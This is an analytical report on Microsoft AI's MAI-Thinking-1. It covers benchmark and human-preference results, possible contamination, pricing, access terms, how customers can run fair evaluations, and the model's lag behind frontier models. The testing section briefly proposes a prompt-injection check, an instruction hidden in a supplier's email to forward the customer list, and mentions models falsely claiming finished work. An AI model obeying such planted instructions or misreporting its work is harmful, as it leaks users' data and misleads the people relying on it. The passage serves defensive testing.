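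Microsoft AI tracked its progress on AIME 2025, SWE-Bench Verified and a hard subset of LiveCodeBench while training the specialists. If it also used those scores to choose between versions or methods, the final results would be a little too high even without leaks, as with the private tests of the base model.

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. Microsoft AI describes a case involving MRCR, a test in which a model has to count and copy passages in a very long text. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60%, against 95% for the best models. The team then made 1,000 examples in the style of the test, and a much smaller model trained on them scored above 90%. Microsoft AI had no evidence that such training made models better at anything else, so it stopped prioritizing the test and left it out of its main tables.

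Microsoft AI published both the low score and the experiment behind its decision to drop the test, though dropping a test on which its model does badly is convenient for the company. The experiment is a reason for caution about everyone's results, because if 1,000 examples can raise a small model's score by that much, a rival's high score on a narrow test may reflect practice more than ability. The lack of dedicated training for Terminal-Bench could likewise explain part of MAI-Thinking-1's poor result there, but we can't tell how much without knowing how the rivals trained their models.

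### Fourteen more tests against Sonnet 4.6

For a broader comparison, Microsoft AI ran both its own model and Sonnet 4.6 on a second group of tests, because many developers publish no official scores for them. It set Sonnet to its maximum reasoning effort. Since the same team ran both models with the same software, these results are easier to compare than those in the first table:

| Test | What it measures | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
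|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, with ten choices per question | 85 | 87 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short answers to difficult factual questions | 31 | 29 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions that a program can check | 69 | 50 |
| AdvancedIF | Following complex instructions, including over several turns | 85 | 86 |
| MultiChallenge | Keeping track of instructions and facts in a conversation | 53 | 57 |
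| GraphWalks | Tracing connections through a long list of links | 90 | 96 |
| BFCL v3 | Choosing tools and giving them the right inputs | 72 | 76 |
| AIR-Bench | Responding safely to risky requests | 88 | 88 |
| CyberSecEval, instructions | Writing code on request without known security flaws | 63 | 62 |
| CyberSecEval, completion | Continuing existing code without adding such flaws | 63 | 56 |
| LongFact | Share of claims in long answers that are correct | 98 | 98 |
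| TruthfulQA | Resisting popular misconceptions | 88 | 88 |
| HealthBench Professional | Answering medical professionals | 35 | 38 |
| MedXpertQA | Specialist medical questions | 43 | 49 |

MAI-Thinking-1 scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 on four tests, lower on seven, and the same on three. On two further tests, which use long documents, it scored lower on LongBench v2 (61 to 66) and higher on CorpusQA (82 to 79). Microsoft AI describes the two models as comparable on most of these tests, which is fair, though Sonnet did better on more of them than MAI-Thinking-1 did.

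MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet have almost equal averages over the 14 tests, at 68.8 and 68.6. The averages are this close because of IFBench, where Microsoft's model leads by 19 points. Without IFBench, Sonnet leads 70.0 to 68.8.

MAI-Thinking-1 probably leads on IFBench because Microsoft AI trained it on the same kind of program-checkable instruction. Microsoft AI credits some of its checking programs to the research that introduced IFBench, but doesn't say whether any of the test's 58 kinds of instruction also appeared in training. MAI-Thinking-1 was slightly behind on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, where the instructions are less mechanical. The model is probably very good at following checkable instructions such as "answer in exactly three sentences", and about as good as Sonnet, or a little worse, at following instructions in general.

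The health results are the clearest weakness. MedXpertQA has 2,450 questions, so a six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models answered fewer than a third of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, so looking up an obscure fact is safer than relying on either model.

Both models' scores of 98 on LongFact are consistent with this, because LongFact counts only the claims that a model includes in its answer. A model can do well by writing about subjects it can cover accurately, whereas each SimpleQA Verified question requires one particular fact.

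### The blind human comparison

Microsoft AI also had people compare MAI-Thinking-1 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, because benchmarks like these don't measure whether people like a model's answers. The comparison used 1,276 English-language tasks, about 30% of which were conversations of several turns. The largest groups were open questions, requests for ideas or advice, and writing tasks, at 13% to 14% each. Others included summaries, help with schoolwork, planning and small talk. Microsoft AI left out tasks that needed a coding environment, image generation or outside tools, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the model works as a coding agent.

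The company Surge AI managed the raters, who were native English speakers and had to pass several rounds of screening. They worked blind, so they didn't know which model had written which answer. Microsoft AI asked them to judge each answer separately on five qualities, using a search engine to check facts, and to mark whether it had no issues, minor ones or major ones. Only then did they choose between the two answers, on a seven-point scale from −1.5 (much worse than the rival's) to 1.5 (much better). In the results below, the differences on the five qualities each have a margin of ±0.02:

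| Result for MAI-Thinking-1 | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins / ties / losses | 49% / 6% / 45% | 43% / 5% / 52% |
| Average preference, from −1.5 to 1.5 | +0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Concision and relevance, from −1 to 1 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Style and tone | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Following instructions | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Factual accuracy | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Completeness | −0.01 | −0.02 |

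The launch post reported only the comparison with Sonnet, saying that "users" preferred MAI-Thinking-1. It gave no numbers, and the "users" were paid raters. Only the technical report shows that the margin was small and that raters preferred Opus to MAI-Thinking-1.

#### How strong the preference was

Microsoft AI doesn't explain what the ±0.06 next to the average means. It is most likely a 95% confidence interval, the usual way to express a margin of error. It is too large to be one standard error, which for 1,276 ratings would be at most 1.5/√1,276, or about 0.04, even if every rating were at one end of the scale or the other. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the true average preference probably lies between 0.01 and 0.13. That range excludes zero, so the result favours Microsoft, but only barely.

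Counting wins and losses gives a weaker result. Assume that each task had one rating. Then 49% is about 625 wins and 45% is about 574 losses. If raters had no real preference, wins and losses should be about equal, and the usual check is to divide the difference by the square root of the total:

z = (625 − 574) / √(625 + 574) ≈ 1.5

Here z is the number of standard errors between the result and an even split. Researchers normally want z to be about 2 before they treat a difference as real. The count alone is inconclusive, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven if there were no true preference.

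The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives 549 wins and 664 losses, with a z of about −3.3. If raters had no preference, a gap that large would arise about once in a thousand times. The evidence that raters preferred Opus to MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet.

The average differs from the count of wins and losses because it also reflects how strongly raters felt. If every win and loss had been worth one point, the average would have been about +0.04 against Sonnet, not +0.07, and −0.09 against Opus, not −0.07. Raters who chose MAI-Thinking-1 probably felt slightly more strongly than those who chose a Claude model. This is a point in its favour, but the differences are so small that rounding could account for part of them.

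Some tasks may have had several ratings. Microsoft AI reports strong agreement between raters, though it gives no figure, and it could only have measured this if more than one person rated some of the tasks. Extra ratings would make the results a bit more certain than calculated.

#### What the raters liked

MAI-Thinking-1's advantage over Sonnet came from concision and style. The two models were level, within the margin of error, on accuracy, completeness and following instructions. Raters also found MAI-Thinking-1 more concise and better in style than Opus, but they preferred Opus overall. Opus was more accurate and followed instructions better, and this seems to have mattered more to raters, even though those differences were smaller.

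Style still matters, because someone who reads fifty answers a day saves time if each is shorter and no less accurate. But style is also the part of a model that a customer can most easily change. If a developer told Sonnet to be brief and skip the introductions, some of Microsoft's advantage might disappear. The comparison can't show how much, because the models were tested without such instructions, as far as Microsoft AI describes.

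#### Copilot logs in the training and the test

Microsoft AI drew the 1,276 tasks from expert-written prompts and from logs of the consumer version of Copilot. It had also used Copilot logs to train the model's style, along with prompts from suppliers and conversations from Arena, the public site for comparing models. It doesn't say how many of the test tasks came from the logs, or whether it kept the training and test conversations separate.

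In the worst case, some prompts appeared in both training and the human-preference test. The model would then have trained on part of the test, with AI judges rewarding a style much like the one the human raters were asked to look for. Nothing Microsoft AI has published shows that this happened, and a careful team would have prevented it.

Even with no shared prompts, MAI-Thinking-1 had an advantage because it was trained on the kinds of request that Copilot users make, phrased the way they phrase them. Anthropic had no access to the Copilot logs. Microsoft's model did best on concision and style, where this training should have helped most. The reward model may have added to the effect, because Microsoft AI trained it on ratings from several suppliers of human raters. If Surge AI was one of those suppliers, MAI-Thinking-1 learned to give answers preferred by people who had similar training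 and instructions to those who judged it.

Copilot users' own requests are the right test if Microsoft wants to know which model would suit them. A law firm or an engineering company has less reason to expect the same result, because its staff ask different questions. Microsoft AI could show how far the preference carries over by publishing the results for the expert-written tasks separately.

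## Getting access and testing the model on one's own work

MAI-Thinking-1 launched in private preview on Microsoft Foundry on 2 June 2026, and customers had to apply for access through Microsoft AI's request form. The company promised a public preview "soon" and opened one on Foundry on 12 August. In mid-November it still described the model as in public preview, and there was no sign of a general release by early December.

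Microsoft hasn't replaced the model. The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) listed new models for coding, cybersecurity, images, voice and transcription, but no new reasoning model. Microsoft AI still offers MAI-Thinking-1 on its website as the model for complex problems.

Foundry seems to be the only place where a business can buy access to MAI-Thinking-1. In June, Thurrott reported that Microsoft's models would soon reach three other hosts, Fireworks AI, Baseten and OpenRouter, but the model directory LLMReference lists only Foundry for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft has not released the model's weights, so customers can't run it on their own machines. People can also chat with it on MAI Labs, Microsoft's site for experimental models, but a business can't use the site for a trial. Microsoft AI limits it to personal, non-commercial use and tells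 users not to use it for school or work.

### What a developer gets

MAI-Thinking-1 reads and writes only text, so a company has to convert scanned pages, screenshots and recordings to text before the model can use them. Applications reach it through Chat Completions, an interface that OpenAI introduced and many other providers have adopted. The application sends a list of messages, each labelled with who wrote it, and receives the next message. According to *Microsoft MAI Models Explained* (Laurent, 2026), the interface works with OpenAI-style code, and customers identify themselves with an access key or a Microsoft Entra account. A program that already uses Chat Completions may need little more than a new address, key and model name, though its prompts will probably need some adjustment.

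Developers can give the model standing instructions. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* explained that these take priority when they conflict with a user's instructions. For example, if a shop tells the model never to promise a refund, the model should follow that rule even when a customer asks it not to.

The model also supports function calling, which lets it use a developer's tools step by step, as it did in training. Microsoft AI says in the Foundry catalogue that the model has "no native tool interface", which seems to mean that it comes with no ready-made tools, such as web search. The application has to supply them all.

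The 256,000-token limit covers the input, reasoning and answer together, and the model can write at most 64,000 of those tokens. Microsoft's example of a 600-page document would use the entire limit, leaving no room for an answer. Reserving the full 64,000 tokens for output leaves space for about 450 pages of input.

The output limit also means that Microsoft's benchmark scores may not fully apply to customers. In its reasoning tests, Microsoft AI allowed the model four times as many tokens per answer as Foundry does. Most scores barely changed at half the test limit, but this doesn't show what happens at Foundry's limit, which is a quarter. Scores on hard problems that need very long reasoning are the most likely to drop.

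Microsoft AI gives conflicting accounts of how much developers can control and see of the model's reasoning. Its product page calls reasoning effort "a first-class control" and says the reasoning can be inspected. Its catalogue entry says the model sets its own effort based on the prompt's complexity. Laurent also cites Microsoft documentation that says the interface can return the reasoning in an encrypted form, which developers can't read. Technical documentation is usually more reliable than a product page, so it is safer for customers to assume they won't see the reasoning, and to check that Foundry accepts an effort setting before relying on one.

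It is also unclear how closely the preview matches the model that Microsoft AI tested in June. The catalogue lists the preview as version 2026-06-01, but in the same entry Microsoft AI describes training that shortened the model's reasoning, to make a typical response cheaper, and gave it more practice with tools. The company doesn't say there whether the published scores came from before or after this training.

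### Regions, capacity and service terms

Laurent reports that Microsoft sells the model only as a "Global Standard" deployment, in which customers pay per token. Microsoft may process prompts for Global deployments in any Azure region where it runs the model, according to its *Models sold directly by Azure region availability*. Stored data stays in the broad geography the customer chose, such as Europe or the Americas. Microsoft offers other models with processing confined to the EU or the United States, but by Laurent's account not this one. A hospital that must keep all processing inside the EU therefore couldn't use it.

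Customers can't reserve capacity for the model either. The catalogue entry advertises reserved capacity, but in wording that Microsoft also uses for other models, and according to the documentation Laurent cites, it isn't available for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft's *Foundry Models定價*, the Taiwanese edition of its price list, gives a reserved-capacity price for only one of the company's own models, the older MAI-DS-R1. A business with heavy traffic at certain hours would have to find out for itself how well the service performs at those times.

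The preview has no service-level agreement, Microsoft's usual commitment on matters such as uptime, and Laurent reports that Microsoft does not recommend it for production work. These terms are standard for a preview, and Microsoft's *How to use reasoning models with Azure AI Foundry Models* gives the same warning. But Microsoft AI's marketing calls the model "enterprise-ready from day one" and displays the logos of the Mayo Clinic, Pearson, McKinsey and Bristol Myers Squibb, without explaining what these organizations use the model for.

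Microsoft AI's announcement, model card and product page don't include limits on requests per minute, a list of regions, or information on how long the company keeps prompts and whether it may train on them. Customers should check their Azure account and contract for these details before sending anything confidential.

### Which Microsoft products use it

Someone who uses Copilot at work has probably not used MAI-Thinking-1, since none of the products that Laurent could match to a named MAI model uses it. GitHub Copilot offers MAI-Code-1-Flash, a much smaller model with 5 billion active parameters, which GitHub updated to version 1.1 in August. MAI-Voice-1 reads Copilot Daily and Copilot Podcasts aloud, and PowerPoint uses MAI-Image-2.5. Dragon Copilot, an assistant for clinicians, uses MAI-Transcribe, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*.

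Microsoft said in September 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, would continue to run on OpenAI's latest models. Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants, lets customers choose between models from several companies. Laurent describes a hypothetical team switching to MAI-Thinking-1 there. Microsoft has not published a complete list of which model runs each feature, so it may use MAI-Thinking-1 in some of them without saying so.

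### What one task costs

Microsoft gave no price in June. Laurent, citing a Microsoft announcement, gives the price as $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. LLMReference's *MAI-Thinking-1 on Microsoft Foundry* listed the same prices in October, plus $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, which is text the service has recently processed and can reuse. Microsoft warns that its list prices are estimates and can vary with a customer's contract, purchase date and currency.

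A demonstration on Microsoft AI's product page shows a far lower price, $0.002 per million tokens. This is probably a unit error, since $2 per million is $0.002 per thousand.

Suppose a company asks the model to read a 140-page supplier contract and list every date by which it must give notice. The token counts here are invented, and the calculation assumes that Microsoft charges for reasoning as output, the usual practice:

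| Part of the task | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and instructions | 60,000 | $2 | $0.120 |
| Reasoning | 20,000 | $8 | $0.160 |
| Answer | 1,000 | $8 | $0.008 |
| Total | 81,000 | | $0.288 |

The reasoning accounts for more than half of the cost and the answer for 3%. If the model used 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the task would cost about 17 cents. If it used its whole output allowance, the task would cost 63 cents. A second question about the same contract could cost 18 cents instead of 29 if the contract is still in the cache.

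The price per token is therefore a poor guide to the price of a task. Laurent gives GPT-5.4's price on Azure as $2.50 for input and $15 for output, so the task would cost 46.5 cents with the same token counts. But if GPT-5.4 could do the job with 9,200 output tokens instead of 21,000, the two models would cost the same. Microsoft (2026) makes a similar argument for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also sells on Foundry, saying that the model costs less per task because it uses fewer output tokens.

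#### Paying for failed attempts

Customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and someone usually has to check each result. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the company keeps trying until one passes, the average cost is:

cost per completed task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / pass rate

Suppose MAI-Thinking-1 gets the contract task right 60% of the time, while an imaginary rival costs three times as much per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Checking takes an employee six minutes, at $30 an hour:

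| | MAI-Thinking-1 | Imaginary rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one attempt | $0.288 | $0.864 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per completed task, tokens only | $0.48 | $0.96 |
| Cost per completed task, with checking | $5.48 | $4.29 |

MAI-Thinking-1 costs half as much if a program can check the results for free, but it costs more if a person has to check them. The low price is therefore most useful for jobs such as fixing code that has good tests. The formula also assumes that trying again can help. If the model misreads the same clause every time, further attempts raise the cost without correcting the error.

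#### Agents and cached input

Caching matters most when the model works as an agent, because the application usually resends the whole history at each step. For example, a hypothetical 30-step task might start with 10,000 tokens, with each step adding 1,000 tokens of model output and a 1,000-token tool reply to the history. The application would send 1.17 million input tokens in total, of which only 68,000 would be new.

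At full price, this task costs $2.58. If the service caches all the text it has already processed, the cost falls to about $0.60. A small change near the start of the text, such as an updated clock time, can stop the cache from working, so developers should check how many tokens Microsoft bills at the lower rate.

#### Maia 200 and the price

Microsoft reports that Maia 200, an AI chip it designed, produces over 40% more tokens than Nvidia's GB200 for the same rack power. That works out at nearly 30% less electricity per token.

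Customers can't see this saving in the price. Microsoft lists a single set of rates for the model, with no discount for requests that run on Maia 200. The company may have allowed for the saving when it set those rates, or it may keep it as profit. Electricity is only part of the cost of running a model, alongside chips and buildings, so the 40% figure would not translate directly into a price cut.

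### Running a fair comparison

A company deciding whether to use the model can start by collecting 100 to 200 tasks from its recent work, with routine and awkward cases in roughly their usual proportions. Finished work is convenient because the company already knows the right outcome. It should set aside another 20 or so tasks for adjusting the prompts, because tuning them on the test tasks would inflate the results.

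The next step is to decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees an answer. For the contract task, the list might have to include every notice date, give the right clause for each and contain no invented dates. If people judge the quality of the answers, they shouldn't know which model wrote each one.

It is worth running the same tasks on at least one current rival. Microsoft made GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol generally available on Foundry on 17 November, so customers can test both through the same Azure account. For programming, the newer MAI Code 2 is also worth testing. Microsoft AI says it reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, which customers can check at the same time.

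Each model should get the same documents, tools, time limit and number of steps, and the company should spend as much effort on one model's prompts as on the other's. Reasoning effort is harder to match. Microsoft's *gpt-6.1-sol* catalogue entry lists several effort settings for that OpenAI model. Running it only at the highest would make it look slow and expensive, and running it only at the lowest might make it look weak, so it is better to test two settings. GPT-6.1 Sol accepts images, so if the real work includes scanned pages, the cost and errors of converting them to text for MAI-Thinking-1 should count against that model.

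#### Repeating runs and reading the result

Running each task about five times shows how reliable a model is, which matters if it will work unattended. A model with a 70% chance of passing a task on each attempt will pass all five only 17% of the time. Repeated runs don't replace new tasks, though, because five runs on one contract don't show how the model handles other contracts.

Small differences can easily be due to chance. Suppose that, on the first run of 100 tasks, both models pass 55 and both fail 20. MAI-Thinking-1 alone passes 8, and the rival alone passes 17. The rival leads by 72 to 63, but only the 25 tasks on which they differ help to separate them:

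z = (17 − 8) / √25 = 1.8

This is just below the usual threshold of about 2. The same proportions over 200 tasks would give a z of 2.5, so the company could either add tasks or accept that the models are close and choose between them on cost.

For each attempt, the company should record the tokens billed, the time taken and the type of error. The slowest 5% of answers are worth reporting separately from the average, because a model that adjusts its own effort may answer most questions quickly and take minutes over a few. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The company could lose a contract because of a missing notice date, but could correct a badly formatted one in a few seconds. False claims of finished work deserve their own category, since they are easy to miss.

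Setting a rule in advance stops the company from explaining away a disappointing result. The rule might be to adopt MAI-Thinking-1 if it costs at least 20% less per completed task than the rival and makes at most as many serious errors. Because the model is still a preview, the company should record which version it tested, keep another model ready and repeat part of the test after any update.

### What to test hardest

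Microsoft's own results suggest that the model is most likely to fail at terminal work, because it did poorly on Terminal-Bench. A test could ask it to repair a broken backup script or find out why a server has run out of disk space. Each attempt should run in a disposable copy of the system, and the tester should check the state of the machine afterwards, since the model's own summary may be wrong.

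Long documents also need careful testing, given the model's weak result on MRCR. A contract that has been amended five times poses a similar problem, because the model has to find the right passage among several that look alike. The company could ask the model what the third amendment changed, and repeat the question with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle and end of the file. It should also compare the model's answers from the whole file with those from the relevant section alone. If the model does much better with the section, adding a search step to pick out relevant passages would improve accuracy and lower the cost.

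Tests of tool calls should include failures, because Microsoft AI shielded its training tasks from temporary faults. A tester can make a booking service time out after it has accepted a payment, then see whether the model checks the booking or pays again. A tester can also hide an instruction in a supplier's email, such as a request to forward the customer list, and see whether the model follows it. Microsoft AI's red-teaming didn't cover tool use, so customers have little other evidence of how the model responds. The tests should use dummy accounts with no access to real money or data.

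Medical questions, another weak area in Microsoft's results, need the strictest marking. Clinicians should write the questions and mark the answers. Some questions should leave out vital information, so that the right response is to ask for it. Clinicians should count confident mistakes separately from answers that admit doubt, because a reader is more likely to act on a confident mistake. A low price per token does not justify using the model for this work if it makes even a few dangerous errors.

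## Comparing the model with the frontier, June to December 2026

Microsoft AI presented MAI-Thinking-1 on 2 June 2026 and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It did not compare the model with the strongest public models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The frontier on launch day

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, five days before Build, according to the software firm Lushbinary (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Google had released its leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 19 February. Opus 4.6 also came out in February, but Anthropic had released two successors by June.

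Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, combines ten benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. A copy of the ranking from 31 May, in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), puts these models at the top:

| Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 57 |
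| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 57 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 54 |

These are each model's best results. GPT-5.5 dropped from 60 to 57 at medium reasoning effort, so a gap of two or three points can depend on the settings as much as on the model.

Microsoft AI could hardly have tested its model against one that was five days old. But it took the rivals' scores in its main table from their developers' publications, so adding Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 would have taken little work. GPT-5.5 had already been out for 40 days. The use of older models in the human comparison is easier to excuse, because collecting ratings on more than a thousand tasks takes time.

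The newer models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also have context windows of about a million tokens each, according to Lushbinary, roughly four times the size of MAI-Thinking-1's. Microsoft's model accepts only text, while Gemini also accepts images and other media.

### The shortage of independent results

Independent measurements of MAI-Thinking-1 are very scarce and may not exist. Press coverage of the model cites no score from the obvious sources (Artificial Analysis, the research group Epoch AI and the public rankings on Arena), although one of their leaderboards could include a result that reporters missed.

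Soon after the launch, *Microsoft strikes out on its own* noted that nobody had yet published an independent evaluation. The model directory LLMReference now lists ten scores for MAI-Thinking-1, all recorded in the first week of June and all identical to Microsoft's own. It ranks the model 15th of 28 on MultiChallenge, based on the 53% that Microsoft AI reported.

At first, the closed preview explained the lack of tests. Customers have been able to use the model through Foundry since 12 August, so an outside tester could have run it. Few did, perhaps because newer and stronger models were available by then.

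The Artificial Analysis index still gives a rough idea of where the model would have ranked in June. Its ten benchmarks include GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench. Kimi K2.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1 on both, and on every other test reported for both models, according to the developers' figures. Microsoft's model would therefore probably have scored below Kimi's 54, at least seven points behind Opus 4.8, though it might have done better on the parts of the index that Microsoft AI didn't report.

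### How many months behind

MAI-Thinking-1's lag behind the frontier is easier to compare across benchmarks in months than in points, because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. For each benchmark, the estimated lag is the number of months between the release of the first frontier model that scored at least as well as MAI-Thinking-1 and the release of MAI-Thinking-1 itself.

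SWE-Bench Pro is the natural benchmark for measuring the lag, since Microsoft based its main coding claim on it. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8%. The earliest frontier model in this report known to have reached that level is Opus 4.6, with 53.4% in February. The lag was therefore about four months at launch, or about six for customers who had to wait for the public preview in August.

The lag is at least four months. Microsoft AI's table doesn't include older frontier models, and if one of them had already passed 52.8%, the lag would be longer.

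Chance could move the estimate in either direction. The model's score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so its true ability on tasks of this kind might correspond to a score as high as 56.4% or as low as 49.2%. At 56.4%, it would be ahead of Opus 4.6 and just behind GPT-5.4, which scored 57.7%. OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.4 by 23 April, so the lag would still be at least 40 days. At 49.2%, the comparison would have to be with models older than Opus 4.6.

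All the models attempted the same tasks, but each developer used its own software and settings, which could shift the scores by a few points. Microsoft AI's blind comparison avoids this problem because the same company chose the tasks and raters for both models. The raters preferred Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%, so by June Microsoft's model had not quite reached the level of Anthropic's February model on the kinds of conversation tested.

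The choice of benchmark affects the comparison more than chance or settings do, and SWE-Bench Pro is the benchmark in Microsoft's table most favourable to MAI-Thinking-1. Opus 4.6 led by only 0.6 points there, but by 7.1 on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on SWE-Bench Verified and 19.4 on Terminal-Bench. Unless Anthropic gained those larger leads in a single release, earlier frontier models had already passed MAI-Thinking-1's scores on those three tests. A fair estimate is therefore that in June the model was at least four months behind the frontier, and probably half a year or more across all its work.

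### The position in December

The leading companies have since released several more generations of models. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

Microsoft AI has published no new benchmark scores for MAI-Thinking-1. The catalogue entry mentions some further training, but Microsoft AI doesn't say that this made the model better at hard problems. If its abilities are about the same as in June, it falls another month behind the frontier every month. The lag is now at least ten months on SWE-Bench Pro, its most favourable test.

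Among models that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the strongest. An earlier version, K2.6, was already ahead of MAI-Thinking-1 in June.

A company that needs the highest quality from a general reasoning model in December therefore has little reason to start with MAI-Thinking-1. The model has to compete on price or on how well it suits a particular job.

### The turn to smaller, specialized models

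On 29 July, Suleyman (2026) argued in *Optimizing the frontier* that the industry would turn from using as many tokens as possible to getting more out of each one. He wrote that companies should choose their own balance between performance and cost.

According to figures that a commenter posted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, MAI-Code-1-Flash, another of Microsoft's June models, scored 51% on SWE-Bench Pro. That is 1.8 points below MAI-Thinking-1, or about 13 of the 731 tasks. MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters in total and a seventh as many active parameters as MAI-Thinking-1. On this kind of work, the larger model's extra computation improves results very little.

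However, test scores don't show whether programmers keep the code. For Visual Studio Code's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), Microsoft measured how often developers accepted the model's suggestions and how much of that code remained after they edited it and when they saved the change to the project. MAI-Code-1-Flash did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini on quality. The larger GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.7 Code did better still, but used 67% to 94% more tokens per turn and needed more turns to reach a finished change.

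These results are more relevant to working programmers than a benchmark, but they come from everyday use rather than a controlled trial. If developers gave their hardest jobs to the larger models, those models would need more tokens and turns even if they were no less efficient, and the results would understate their lead on quality.

Microsoft AI also built a model specialized for Excel from MAI-Code-1-Flash. In July, the company reported that this model was on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks in live use, and more cost-efficient. A small model can learn the requests that make up most of a spreadsheet program's traffic, but rare, complicated requests may still need a larger one.

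#### The Ignite announcement

Microsoft announced seven more models at its Ignite conference on 17 November. They include MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash for programming, MAI Cyber 2 Flash for finding and fixing security flaws, and MAI Image 2.7. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) also lists MAI Realtime 1, for spoken conversation, and Decision 1.1, for quick choices such as where to send a customer's request.

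None of them is a general reasoning model, so none replaces MAI-Thinking-1. MAI-Base-2, the larger base model that Microsoft AI presented in October, would be an obvious foundation for a successor, but there was no sign of one by early December.

Decision 1.1 also shows that Microsoft still builds on other companies' work. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, reported that Microsoft based it on Google's Gemma 4, and treated it separately from the MAI family. Decision 1.1 picks from a limited set of answers and gives a confidence score with each, so a program can pass doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model. A reasoning model could do this too, but writing out its reasoning each time would be slow and expensive.

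#### What MAI Code 2 can do for the money

Microsoft AI says that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, gives the scores behind this claim, which come from MSBench, Microsoft's own set of coding tests. Microsoft ran the models in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, at maximum reasoning effort:

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
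|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Cost per task | $0.309 | $6.306 |

MAI Code 2 beats Opus 5.5 on two of the tests but trails it by 14.4 points on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov describes as a test of complex work across a whole project. Without SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 would have the higher average, 69.9% to 67.9%. Microsoft says it has not yet tuned the model for agents that work alone for long periods.

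Part of the price advantage comes from a discount that halves Microsoft's price until 17 May 2027. MAI Code 2 now costs about 5% as much per task as Opus 5.5, and will cost about 10% as much when the discount ends. The cost per solved task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate, is 49 cents now and will be 98 cents at full price, compared with $9.66 for Opus.

Opus 5.5 can be worth its higher price when people have to check the work. Assuming each attempt on SWE-Atlas costs the same as the MSBench average, MAI Code 2 is cheaper per solved task if checking an attempt costs less than about $18. Above that, Opus 5.5 is cheaper because it fails less often. At $30 an hour, $18 pays for about 35 minutes, and reviewing a change that affects a whole project can easily take longer. MAI Code 2 has a clear cost advantage on short bug fixes with good tests, which are quick to check.

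Microsoft AI again left some of the newest competing models out of its comparisons. It omitted the stronger Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic had published results on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The coding comparison used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, although Microsoft put GPT-6.2 Sol on general sale the day it announced MAI Code 2. Microsoft's results also lacked outside confirmation. On 19 November, Aleinikov noted that Artificial Analysis did not yet list MAI Code 2, and that programmers on Hacker News were waiting for its results.

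#### Adapting a model to one customer

The argument for small models is strongest when a customer has a narrow job and plenty of past examples. On Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* page, a developer of automated-driving software describes using the company's past corrections to adapt MAI Code 2 Flash to MISRA, a set of rules for writing reliable code in cars. The adapted model produced usable fixes in 44% of the cases where the frontier models' fixes had needed human rework, at less than a tenth of the cost.

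That result is useful, but it covers only cases in which the frontier models had fallen short. Judging which was better overall would also require knowing how often the small model failed where the large ones succeeded. Microsoft also chose the testimonial. A customer could still repeat the exercise, since Dotson reports that Foundry can now run reinforcement learning on an organization's own data for models that support it.

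### A first attempt or a product

Microsoft's defenders think the June scores are the wrong thing to focus on. Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* conceded that the company was playing catch-up, but called comparing benchmarks "the easy storyline" and considered Microsoft's approach more important. Microsoft AI's launch post likewise gave the development process more weight than any single model, and described a system that could keep absorbing better data and more computing power.

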